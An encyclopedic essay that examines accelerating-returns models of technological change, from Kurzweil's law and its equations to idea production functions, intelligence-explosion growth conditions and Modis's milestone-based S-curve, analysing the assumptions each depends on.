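# Accelerating-returns models of technological change and the assumptions about progress rates they depend on

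## What accelerating-returns models claim

Accelerating-returns models of technological change hold that technology helps people make more technology, so the pace of change rises over time. The best known is the "law of accelerating returns" proposed by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Economists, demographers and computer scientists have proposed others. The models differ on how steeply the pace rises and how long it can keep rising.

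Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, contrasts two ways of forecasting technological change. People who take the "intuitive linear" view assume that the current rate of change will continue. He considers this a natural mistake, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. On the "historical exponential" view, which he recommends, the rate itself keeps rising, and he estimates that it doubles about every ten years. He concludes that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

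The figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century is easy to reproduce. If the rate doubles every decade and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first decade yields 20 years' worth of progress at the starting rate, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. The first 25 years yield a century's worth, which matches Kurzweil's number. If the rate instead rises smoothly within each decade, the total for the century drops to about 14,800, so the round figure is somewhat high. Half of the total falls in the last ten years, so Kurzweil (2005), in the Long Now Foundation talk *Kurzweil's Law*, gave 10,000 years of change for the next ninety years and 20,000 for the next hundred.

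A "year of progress" is harder to define. Kurzweil equates the overall rate of progress with the rate of paradigm shifts, a paradigm being one technical approach to a task, such as the vacuum tube or the integrated circuit. By the year 1000, he writes, such a shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. His figure of 20,000 years of progress therefore depends on a judgment about what counts as a shift.

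### The steps of the law

Kurzweil states the law as a list of observations about "evolutionary processes", which he says include both living things and technology. The first observation is that the better methods produced by one stage are used to build the next. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004, when Kurzweil published *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, they were using computer workstations to work out many details of the next generation. According to Kurzweil, this feedback makes the "returns" of the process, meaning its speed, cost-effectiveness or general power, rise exponentially.

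In another feedback, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the growth rate itself. Kurzweil's evidence is the price-performance of computers, or how much calculating speed a fixed sum buys. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

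Any single paradigm follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off as the approach nears its limit. Kurzweil claims that a new paradigm then takes over and starts a new S-curve, so the series as a whole keeps climbing. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could not be made any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil counted at least four such shifts in computing. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to run out by 2019 at the latest, and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

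The argument depends most on the handover from one paradigm to the next. Better tools explain why a paradigm improves quickly while it still has room to improve, but not why a successor should be ready when it reaches its limits. Kurzweil argues that a maturing paradigm creates pressure to find a replacement, which draws research funding. That is a good reason to expect a search, but he relies on past cases to argue that the search will succeed. In 2001, these were four successful handovers in computing and a looser set of parallels in memory, communications and DNA sequencing.

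Kurzweil also argues that the process will not run out of resources. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until the food runs out, but an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated results and the variety of its surroundings, both of which he calls "relatively unbounded". He grants that matter and energy limit computation, but he does not expect that limit to be reached this century. He traces the pattern back to the first living cells as a sequence of epochs.

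### Shapes of growth

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, computer scientist Ed Felten defines exponential growth as growth in which a quantity's increase is proportional to its size. Such growth can be slow, even though "exponential" just means fast in everyday speech. A bank balance earning 1% a year takes about 70 years to double, and an economy growing at a steady 3% takes about 23 years. In both cases, the doubling time stays the same as the quantity grows. The easiest way to tell the other curves apart is to see how their doubling times change.

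In the table below, every quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year. Each entry is the number of years a doubling takes.

| Type of growth | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 1 every year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
| Exponential (doubles every year) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
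| Double exponential (the growth rate itself doubles every year) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | Ever quicker, but finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic (grows in proportion to the square of its size) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | Infinite at the end of year 2 |
| S-curve, or logistic curve (ceiling at 40) | 1 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.36 | 2.49 | Never reaches 64 |

Doubling times shrink towards zero in both the double exponential and the hyperbolic rows, but only the hyperbolic doubling times have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes one year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the formula breaks down at that point. The double exponential's doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, so its formula never breaks down.

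*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) models a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its size raised to some power. The quantity grows exponentially if the power is exactly 1, but reaches infinity at a finite date if the power is even slightly higher. With a power of 1.1 instead of 2, reaching infinity takes only ten times longer.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) retells a case of hyperbolic growth that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 1996. Chalmers supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. These machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series would be complete within four years. Chalmers adds that physical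 limits would stop the process at some point.

The S-curve's third doubling in the table takes only 13% longer than its first, so someone who had measured only the early part would need very clean data to notice a ceiling. A good exponential fit to the data so far is therefore weak evidence about which curve a technology is on.

The word "accelerating" is also ambiguous. In plain exponential growth, the amount added each year rises while the percentage growth rate stays fixed. Kurzweil's 20,000-year figure requires only this kind of growth, since a rate of progress that doubles every ten years is itself a plain exponential. Under his law, however, the percentage rises too. Evidence that percentage growth rates have stayed flat would count against the double exponential and hyperbolic versions, but not against the plain exponential one.

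### Where the idea came from

Almost a century before Kurzweil's essay, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a version of the law with the same ten-year doubling time. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904, he measured progress by the world's coal output, which, counted as usable power, had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Adams checked the ratio against the power of ocean steamers. He started from 30,000 horsepower in 1905, halved it for each earlier decade, and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835, which he found accurate enough. He thought the human mind had so far kept up with the forces it released, but "would need to jump" to continue doing so.

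In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, finished in 1909, Adams divided history into phases of thought, each lasting, in years, the square root of the one before. A Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years and an Ethereal Phase of about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Extending the Mechanical Phase by a hundred years moved the limit to about 2025. Both dates have passed, but the rule was unsound from the start because the square root of a duration depends on the unit. If the 300 years are counted in days, the Electric Phase lasts 331 days. Later attempts to calculate a date from a series of shrinking historical stages use better arithmetic but still rely on convenient choices.

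The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's summary, which he printed without quotation marks, though later writers, including Kurzweil, attribute them to von Neumann.

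The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a different mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

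The roboticist Hans Moravec tied these ideas to hardware trends. In *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in Finney's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec modeled the feedback mathematically. A constant number of people working at a steady pace produces an ordinary Moore's law, and he asked what happens once computers create the knowledge instead.

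Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first in print on the Singularity in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that spread the term, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if the prediction failed, hardware performance would level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design.

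Kurzweil popularized the idea. He set out his law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), based *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on it, and defended the same timetable in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, gives the two dates he has repeated most: by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can, and by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

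### Three claims under one word

By the time Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed the literature, "singularity" had at least nine meanings. One of them, the moment when change is at its fastest and begins to slow, is close to the opposite of what Kurzweil has in mind. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found three main groupings:

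- **Accelerating change:** technology grows exponentially or faster, and economic and social change go with it. This is Kurzweil's law.
- **A prediction horizon:** rapid change, or the arrival of superhuman minds, makes the future impossible to foresee from present knowledge. Vinge wrote of a point at which "our models must be discarded".
- **An intelligence explosion:** smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop and end far above human level. This is Good's argument. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* divides it further by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or chip production as well.

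Each of these claims can be true without the others. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate from a very low start. It gets little attention until it crosses the narrow range of human intelligence, and then it seems to leap suddenly, though its progress hasn't accelerated. By contrast, Vinge read von Neumann's remark as being about ordinary progress speeding up without superhuman minds, though Vinge himself considered those minds the essence of the matter.

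Records of past technology, population and output are evidence about accelerating change. Sandberg doubts that they can support or refute the other two claims, since an intelligence explosion would start from something that has not existed before. Neither a smooth historical curve nor a flattening one shows whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

In their bold forms, the claims conflict. Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that someone who extends today's Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both rival views. Nobody can draw the curve that far if such minds are unpredictable, and the old curve will be too slow if they speed up research. Kurzweil is open to this objection. His 2001 essay uses a single formula to predict that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023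 and of all human brains around 2049. Yet the same essay imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who use their abilities to become more intelligent still, which is Good's argument applied to a larger group. Kurzweil also accepts that it is hard to see past the horizon, but denies that it is impossible.

Kurzweil defines the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it ruptures "the fabric of human history", but he states that mathematically "the growth rates remain finite". *Machines of Loving Grace*, by contrast, takes the name from a function that goes to infinity, in this case the rate of progress. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compares the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, and where densities are large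 but not infinite. His singularity is therefore a matter of degree. A hyperbolic formula breaks down at a particular date, which can be taken as the date of the singularity, but a double exponential has no such point, so a forecaster who wants a year from it must first choose how much change is enough. For his 2045 date, Kurzweil chose a factor of a billion.

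## The equations, and the assumptions they need

Kurzweil's law, when stated in words, does not specify how much each advance helps the next. He also wrote it as a set of equations simple enough to solve by hand. Small changes to these equations turn exponential growth into growth that slows down or growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Two proportions and an exponential

Kurzweil starts with two quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a fixed sum of money. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, so twice the knowledge makes computers twice as powerful for the price. He also assumes that computers help to produce knowledge, so W grows at a speed proportional to V. With c₁ and c₂ as constants, and dW/dt as the speed at which W grows:

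V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is exponential growth. The solution is

W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the starting level and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. V is a fixed multiple of W, so it grows at the same rate. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, both double every two years and go on doing so.

Kurzweil calls his first equation, V = W, conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor layout, for example, each speed up the machine by their own factor. In his 1999 equations, Moravec modeled this by setting V = exp(W), so that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same amount. If computers then produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, V reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec thought this assumption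 too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and he weakened it in stages. V still reached infinity when he replaced W with its fourth root, and stopped doing so only when he reduced the equation to V = W. The infinity returned when he assumed that the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power grows as W². Kurzweil's "conservative" assumption therefore determines the type of growth his model produces.

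### Adding money, and an algebraic slip

A fixed growth rate can't explain Kurzweil's own computing record, in which the doubling time fell from three years to one. He therefore adds N, the spending on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially: N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that people pay for, which is N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

The percentage growth rate of W is everything in front of the W. It rises in step with spending, so if spending doubles in ten years, the growth rate doubles too. Adding up the growth rate over time gives the level of knowledge. With k standing for c₁c₂c₃:

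W = W₀ exp[(k/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1)]

This solution is a true double exponential because its exponent contains another exponential. Kurzweil gives it, apart from a constant factor, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

His 2001 essay has a different formula for the same equations:

W = C₁C₂ (C₃^(C₆t))^(C₇t)

The printed formula reduces to C₁C₂ × C₃^(C₆C₇t²), because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. This is an exponential of t squared, although the nested powers make it look like a double exponential. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, rather than by the same percentage as in Kurzweil's equations. The printed formula would be right if spending grew by a fixed sum each year.

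The two formulas diverge widely over a century. Suppose both give a growth rate of 10% a year in year 10 and 20% in year 20. By year 100, the printed formula gives 100% a year and the equations give 5,120%. Sandberg repeats the slip in his survey, where he writes the solution as exp(Ct²) and calls it a double exponential. The slip does not affect the dates in Kurzweil's essay, because he calculated them from a separate formula, a true double exponential that he had fitted to the computing record.

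A more serious problem is that the equations make the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending. A change from doubling every three years to doubling every year triples the growth rate, so spending on computation should also have tripled between the early twentieth century and 2001. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. A third of that would have been over $300 billion a year when engineers were building mechanical calculators and relay machines. Spending must have risen far more than threefold, so each dollar bought a smaller and smaller percentage improvement, and Kurzweil's equations have no term for this decline.

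Sandberg questions the spending term for the opposite reason. He sees no clear reason why N should grow independently of W, since new knowledge makes an economy richer and able to spend more. If N were proportional to W, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W² and reach infinity in finite time.

Kurzweil accepts the mathematics but finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. He prefers a growth speed of W + W log W, which he justifies by analogy with a network. A network of n users serves n people, and he thinks its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of n. The solution to this equation is also a double exponential. But a double exponential eventually passes any fixed limit, so finite matter and energy would stop it too, which weakens his objection to infinite knowledge.

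### The idea production function

Economists use a more general equation that leaves the returns to research open. It comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In this idea production function, A is the level of technology, S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant:

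growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research effort is applied at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats 1 as the maximum because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate.

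The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 0, a team of fixed size achieves the same percentage improvement every year, however far the technology has come. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the team's percentage improvement. Economists call this "fishing out" because researchers find the easy ideas first. A negative β would mean that earlier discoveries make further percentage gains easier.

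Well-known theories of growth are special cases of this equation. Setting λ = 1 and β = 0 gives the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant research staff produces exponential growth. If both exponents are 0, technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how much research anyone does.

The ratio λ/β, written r, is the returns to research. To see what it means, suppose that research effort grows by a constant percentage each year. Technology can then grow steadily only if the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty:

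λ × growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

The growth rate of A is therefore r times the growth rate of S. When effort grows at a constant rate, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If r is 0.5, effort has to grow by 4% a year for technology to grow by 2%. If effort stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

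The returns, r, therefore can't be estimated from a smooth exponential record without data on the inputs. A technology that improves by 40% a year could have r = 2 with effort growing at 20%, or r = 0.5 with effort growing at 80%. The first would be a good candidate for a runaway process, while the second depends on a continually growing number of researchers.

### When technology supplies its own researchers

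So far, S has come from outside. Accelerating-returns models add that technology does some of the research itself. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the extreme case, in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. A is then the efficiency of the AI systems. Doubling it doubles the amount of research they can do, so S is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

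growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies research output by 2^λ but makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises. Growth is then hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is exactly 1, A drops out of the right-hand side and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

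Suppose, for example, that β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The second doubling needs twice as much research. With r = 1.2, the improved technology makes research go 2.3 times as fast, so the second doubling takes 13% less time than the first. With r = 0.8, research goes 1.74 times as fast, so the second doubling takes 15% longer. Each later doubling time differs from the one before it by the same ratio. All times in the table are in months.

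| Returns r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | Time to grow 32-fold | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6 | 46 | 70 | Infinite near month 93 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 120 | Doubles every 12 months |
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 24 | 81 | 242 | Keeps growing, ever more slowly |

The 93 months are the sum of a geometric series, 12/(1 − 0.871). With r = 0.8, growth slows, but technology still improves a thousandfold in about 20 years without outside help. The three cases are hard to tell apart at first because the lengths of their second doublings differ by less than four months.

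The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. With β = 1, an r of 1.2 requires λ to be 1.2, which is above the maximum that Ord allows. Setting λ to 1 and β to 0.83 also gives r = 1.2, but each doubling is then only 11% shorter than the last, and the model reaches infinity at month 110 instead of month 93. Ord uses r to mean 1 + λ − β. Both this and λ/β equal 1 when λ = β, but they are not generally interchangeable.

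Kurzweil's first pair of equations is the middle row of the table. Computing power is the research input, so S is V, which is proportional to W. Since dW/dt is proportional to V, the percentage growth rate of W is proportional to V/W. This matches the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 1, so r is exactly 1. Kurzweil does not argue for this value. It comes from writing both relationships as plain proportions, which implies that a calculation adds the same amount of knowledge however much people already know. If V grew as W to the power 0.9, W would grow more slowly than an exponential, and at a power of 1.1 it would reach infinity in finite time.

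His double exponential depends on the same coincidence, because it can continue forever only if r is exactly 1. With outside spending growing at a steady rate n, research effort is proportional to N times A. If r is 1, the growth rate of technology climbs with spending forever. If r is below 1, the growth rate eventually levels off at n × r/(1 − r). With spending growing by 5% a year, the limit is 20% a year for r = 0.8 and 5% for r = 0.5. If r is above 1, growth again reaches infinity. With r slightly below 1, growth could speed up for decades before levelling off, which would look much like a double exponential over a short record. A value below 1 would also help explain why the growth rate of computing power rose so much less than spending did.

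Ord offers a better reason to expect fast growth that doesn't reach infinity in finite time. The equations treat feedback as continuous, but an improved AI system can help only after its design and training are finished. He calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are. Feedback that would produce hyperbolic growth in continuous time then produces double-exponential growth or something similar. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, for example, the generation time shrinks too slowly. Ord concludes that strong feedback normally produces growth that is faster than exponential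 but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

Real feedback also runs through more than one channel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for accelerating growth in AI software that allows for this. Suppose a 1% gain in software efficiency directly raises the yearly amount of further improvement by 0.4%, and also makes AI systems 1% more capable, which raises that amount by another 0.5%. The total is 0.9%, less than the original 1%, so the percentage growth rate falls. If the total were above 1%, growth would accelerate without any increase in outside inputs. The paper also includes loops in which more capable AI raises income, which pays for more computing equipment and data.

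Whether a technology is above or below the threshold is an empirical question. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 for r in the US economy as a whole. For AI software, Eth and Davidson think returns are probably high enough for acceleration once AI does all the research (*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is still too weak today.

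### Six assumptions

To get from these equations to a general law of technological progress, a forecaster has to make six assumptions.

**The models assume that progress can be measured the same way in every era.** In Kurzweil's equations, a unit of knowledge has to mean the same thing for a relay calculator as for a microchip. His wider law also needs paradigm shifts from different centuries to be similar enough to count together. The choice of measure affects r. Halving the width of a transistor lets four times as many fit on a chip, so the same research counts as one doubling if progress is measured by width and two if it is measured by density, which makes r twice as high. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether A should be some measured quantity, its logarithm or its exponential. The threshold of r = 1 applies directly only if A measures how much research effort the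 technology supplies. Epoch AI warns that some measures of software progress, such as how much training data a system needs, do not measure this exactly.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. For chess programs, it could mean the people working on the best engines or everyone who studies game-playing software, and in a young field the narrower group usually grows faster. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who had wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. They left it out because they didn't know how to count all the research behind the electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to the fall.

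**Returns do not fall too fast.** The limit depends on who does the research. As long as people do it, a growing number of researchers can make up for any fall in returns. If technology has to supply all its own research effort, accelerating growth requires β to be smaller than λ. The models also treat β as constant, though it could rise. Sandberg considers a universe with a finite number of useful facts. As fewer remain, each is harder to find, and knowledge follows an S-curve. Some parts of a technology have obvious ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level software that already runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve only twofold.

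**Inputs keep growing.** If r is 0.5, research effort has to quadruple every time technology doubles. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains how progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work. More people can work in parallel, and writing, printing and digital networks save them from repeating what others have done. This speedup can continue only while the number of researchers, or the amount each can do, keeps rising. Research spending can also grow faster than the economy only until it makes up a large share of the economy.

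The two resources that Kurzweil calls "relatively unbounded" are the order that an evolutionary process has already built up and the "chaos" of its surroundings. His examples of order are DNA, which allowed faster evolutionary experiments, and the animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion, which prepared the way for organs such as the brain. The chaos consists of mutations and changing environments in biology, and of human ingenuity and changing markets in technology.

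Kurzweil has a point about ideas, since using one does not use it up. Sandberg also finds an upper limit less obvious for knowledge than for physical growth. Even a civilization expanding at the speed of light would gain space only as the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. But the N in Kurzweil's equations is money, not either of his two resources, and it has to buy engineers' time, factories and electricity, which are scarce. A plentiful supply of ideas does not guarantee that spending on them will keep growing exponentially.

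Kurzweil's verbal argument depends on a new paradigm arriving when the old one is exhausted, but his equations contain no S-curves and so leave out this handover. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, expects little delay because the next approach is generally in niche use by then, as transistors were in radios. He also points to large investments in three-dimensional molecular computing, made when flat chips still had at least a decade of improvement left.

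If each paradigm brings ten doublings in ten years and a five-year wait for the next one follows, the average doubling takes 18 months instead of 12. For progress to keep accelerating, these waits also have to shrink. High returns within one paradigm are no evidence about how long the wait for the next one will be.

**Accelerating-returns models assume that no slow-improving input limits overall growth.** In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that essential inputs that are hard to improve may hold growth back, however fast everything else improves. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. They find that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

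Suppose a task has two necessary steps, each using half of the computing time. Making one step ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and making it a thousand times as efficient cuts it by just under 50%. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a cause of "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved step takes nearly all the computing time. They suggest that the slow input in AI research could be human judgment, data or the computing power for experiments. The minimum generation time in Ord's argument has a similar effect.

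Applying the equations to technology in general assumes that computing is typical of it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* derives the equations for computing and adds that the formulas are similar for other kinds of evolution, especially those based on information. But computing is unusual because engineers use computers to design computers, which is why V appears in both of the first two equations. A better bridge does little to help anyone design the next one. For bridges, vaccines or crops to follow the same law, faster computing has to speed up research in those fields too, including the parts that involve construction sites, patients and growing seasons.

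Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI gets better and better at improving algorithms, but the broader abilities that the economy needs do not accelerate, perhaps for lack of suitable data. The equations could then be correct for AI software and still predict economic growth poorly.

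## Lists of milestones: history as a sequence of epochs

Kurzweil derived his equations from computing, but he claims that the acceleration began long before computers. His evidence for the earlier stages is a list of dated events, such as the first cells, the first stone tools and the printing press. He divides this history into six epochs and measures how quickly one event followed another.

### The six epochs

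Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, tells the epochs apart by where information resides.

| Epoch | Store of information | What leads to the next epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Carbon, which can bond in four directions, forms more and more intricate molecules until some copy themselves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | DNA-guided evolution produces animals with senses and nervous systems |
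| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells | Humans make abstract models of the world and have the thumbs to act on them |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Engineers master the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined | A vastly larger and mostly nonbiological intelligence spreads beyond Earth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

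The first step of Kurzweil's law, in which each stage builds the next, also links the epochs. He calls this link "indirection". DNA, for example, kept a record of what had worked in earlier organisms, and evolution built on that record until animals had brains. He adds that technology moves far faster than biology. The most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while computer capacity was doubling roughly every year.

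The last two epochs are forecasts. In a talk for Big Think, Kurzweil places the present in an advanced stage of the fourth epoch. The fifth, when his singularity begins, requires machines as intelligent as people and nanotechnology to put them inside human bodies and brains. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns matter and energy into something close to an ideal computer. How fast it spreads depends on whether anyone finds a way around the speed of light.

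Indirection is a reason for the order of the epochs but not for their timing, so any claim about speed has to come from the dated events. Brains could not have evolved before DNA, but we can't infer from this how long they should have taken to appear, and most living things still have no brain. The scheme also contains only three completed transitions and follows only the line of descent that leads to humans.

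### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots each event as a point. The horizontal axis gives the number of years since the event, and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that runs from the origin of life, about two billion years before the first complex cells, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

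On this line, the gap after an event is a roughly fixed fraction of the event's age. If the fraction is one half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Kurzweil describes this growth as exponential, but it is hyperbolic, and its mathematical singularity falls on whatever date the compiler counts back from.

The line also conflicts with Kurzweil's claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, so that the time between them halves. Ten doublings separate 1900 from 2000, so if a shift took five years in 2000, it would have taken about 5,000 years in 1900. Yet a version of the chart in Kurzweil's book uses milestones with a gap of 50 years after 1900 and 45 years after 1950. On a line where each gap is half the time left before the limit, the gap takes a century to halve when the limit is 200 years away, and takes ten years only when the limit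 is 20 years away.

Kurzweil anticipates the objection that he picked events to suit the line. He combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points form a thicker band with the same slope. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected these lists for his own research and drew the opposite conclusion from them.

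### Modis's S-curve

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) tried to measure how complexity has grown since the Big Bang. He had started with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice could be biased. He then gathered thirteen lists, one of them his own, with 302 dates in total.

To merge the lists, Modis sorted the dates into buckets that get wider further back in time, setting the boundaries so that each bucket held one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28. The merging distorts some dates. For example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs shares a cluster with later events, so it appears at 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late.

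Complexity has no agreed unit, so Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all milestones are equally important. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. If one list had more milestones than another for the same period, he scaled its values so that both lists added the same total. His "complexity" is thus the inverse of the gap between milestones, and the data contain no separate measure of it.

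Modis plotted these values against each milestone's number in the sequence, rather than its date, and fitted two curves. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the last. The other curve is the slope of an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, then peaks and falls. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that the S-curve assumes progress is proportional both to the complexity already reached and to the fraction still undiscovered. The S-curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and was steepest around 1990. On this curve, the next three milestones fall around 2038, 2083 and 2152.

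A curve that is exponential in the milestone's number is hyperbolic in time, because each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before. Modis's exponential fit starts with a gap of 13.4 years and places every later milestone within less than 26 years. He considered this absurd, and he also holds that all natural growth eventually levels off.

The evidence for a peak around 1990 is thin. The two curves separate only at the latest milestones, where each cluster held a single date and Modis had to assign the error margins arbitrarily. Most of those dates came from his own list, since Sagan's was the only other one to reach the twentieth century. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments". He also concluded from the symmetry of the S-curve that the universe is about halfway through its life, but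 the spacing of a few recent inventions is weak support for that claim.

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the exercise with 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and concedes that choosing them is subjective. The peak now falls between the milestones he dates to 1995 (the Internet) and 2023 (AI). This puts it about a decade in the past, as it was in 2002. He expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050.

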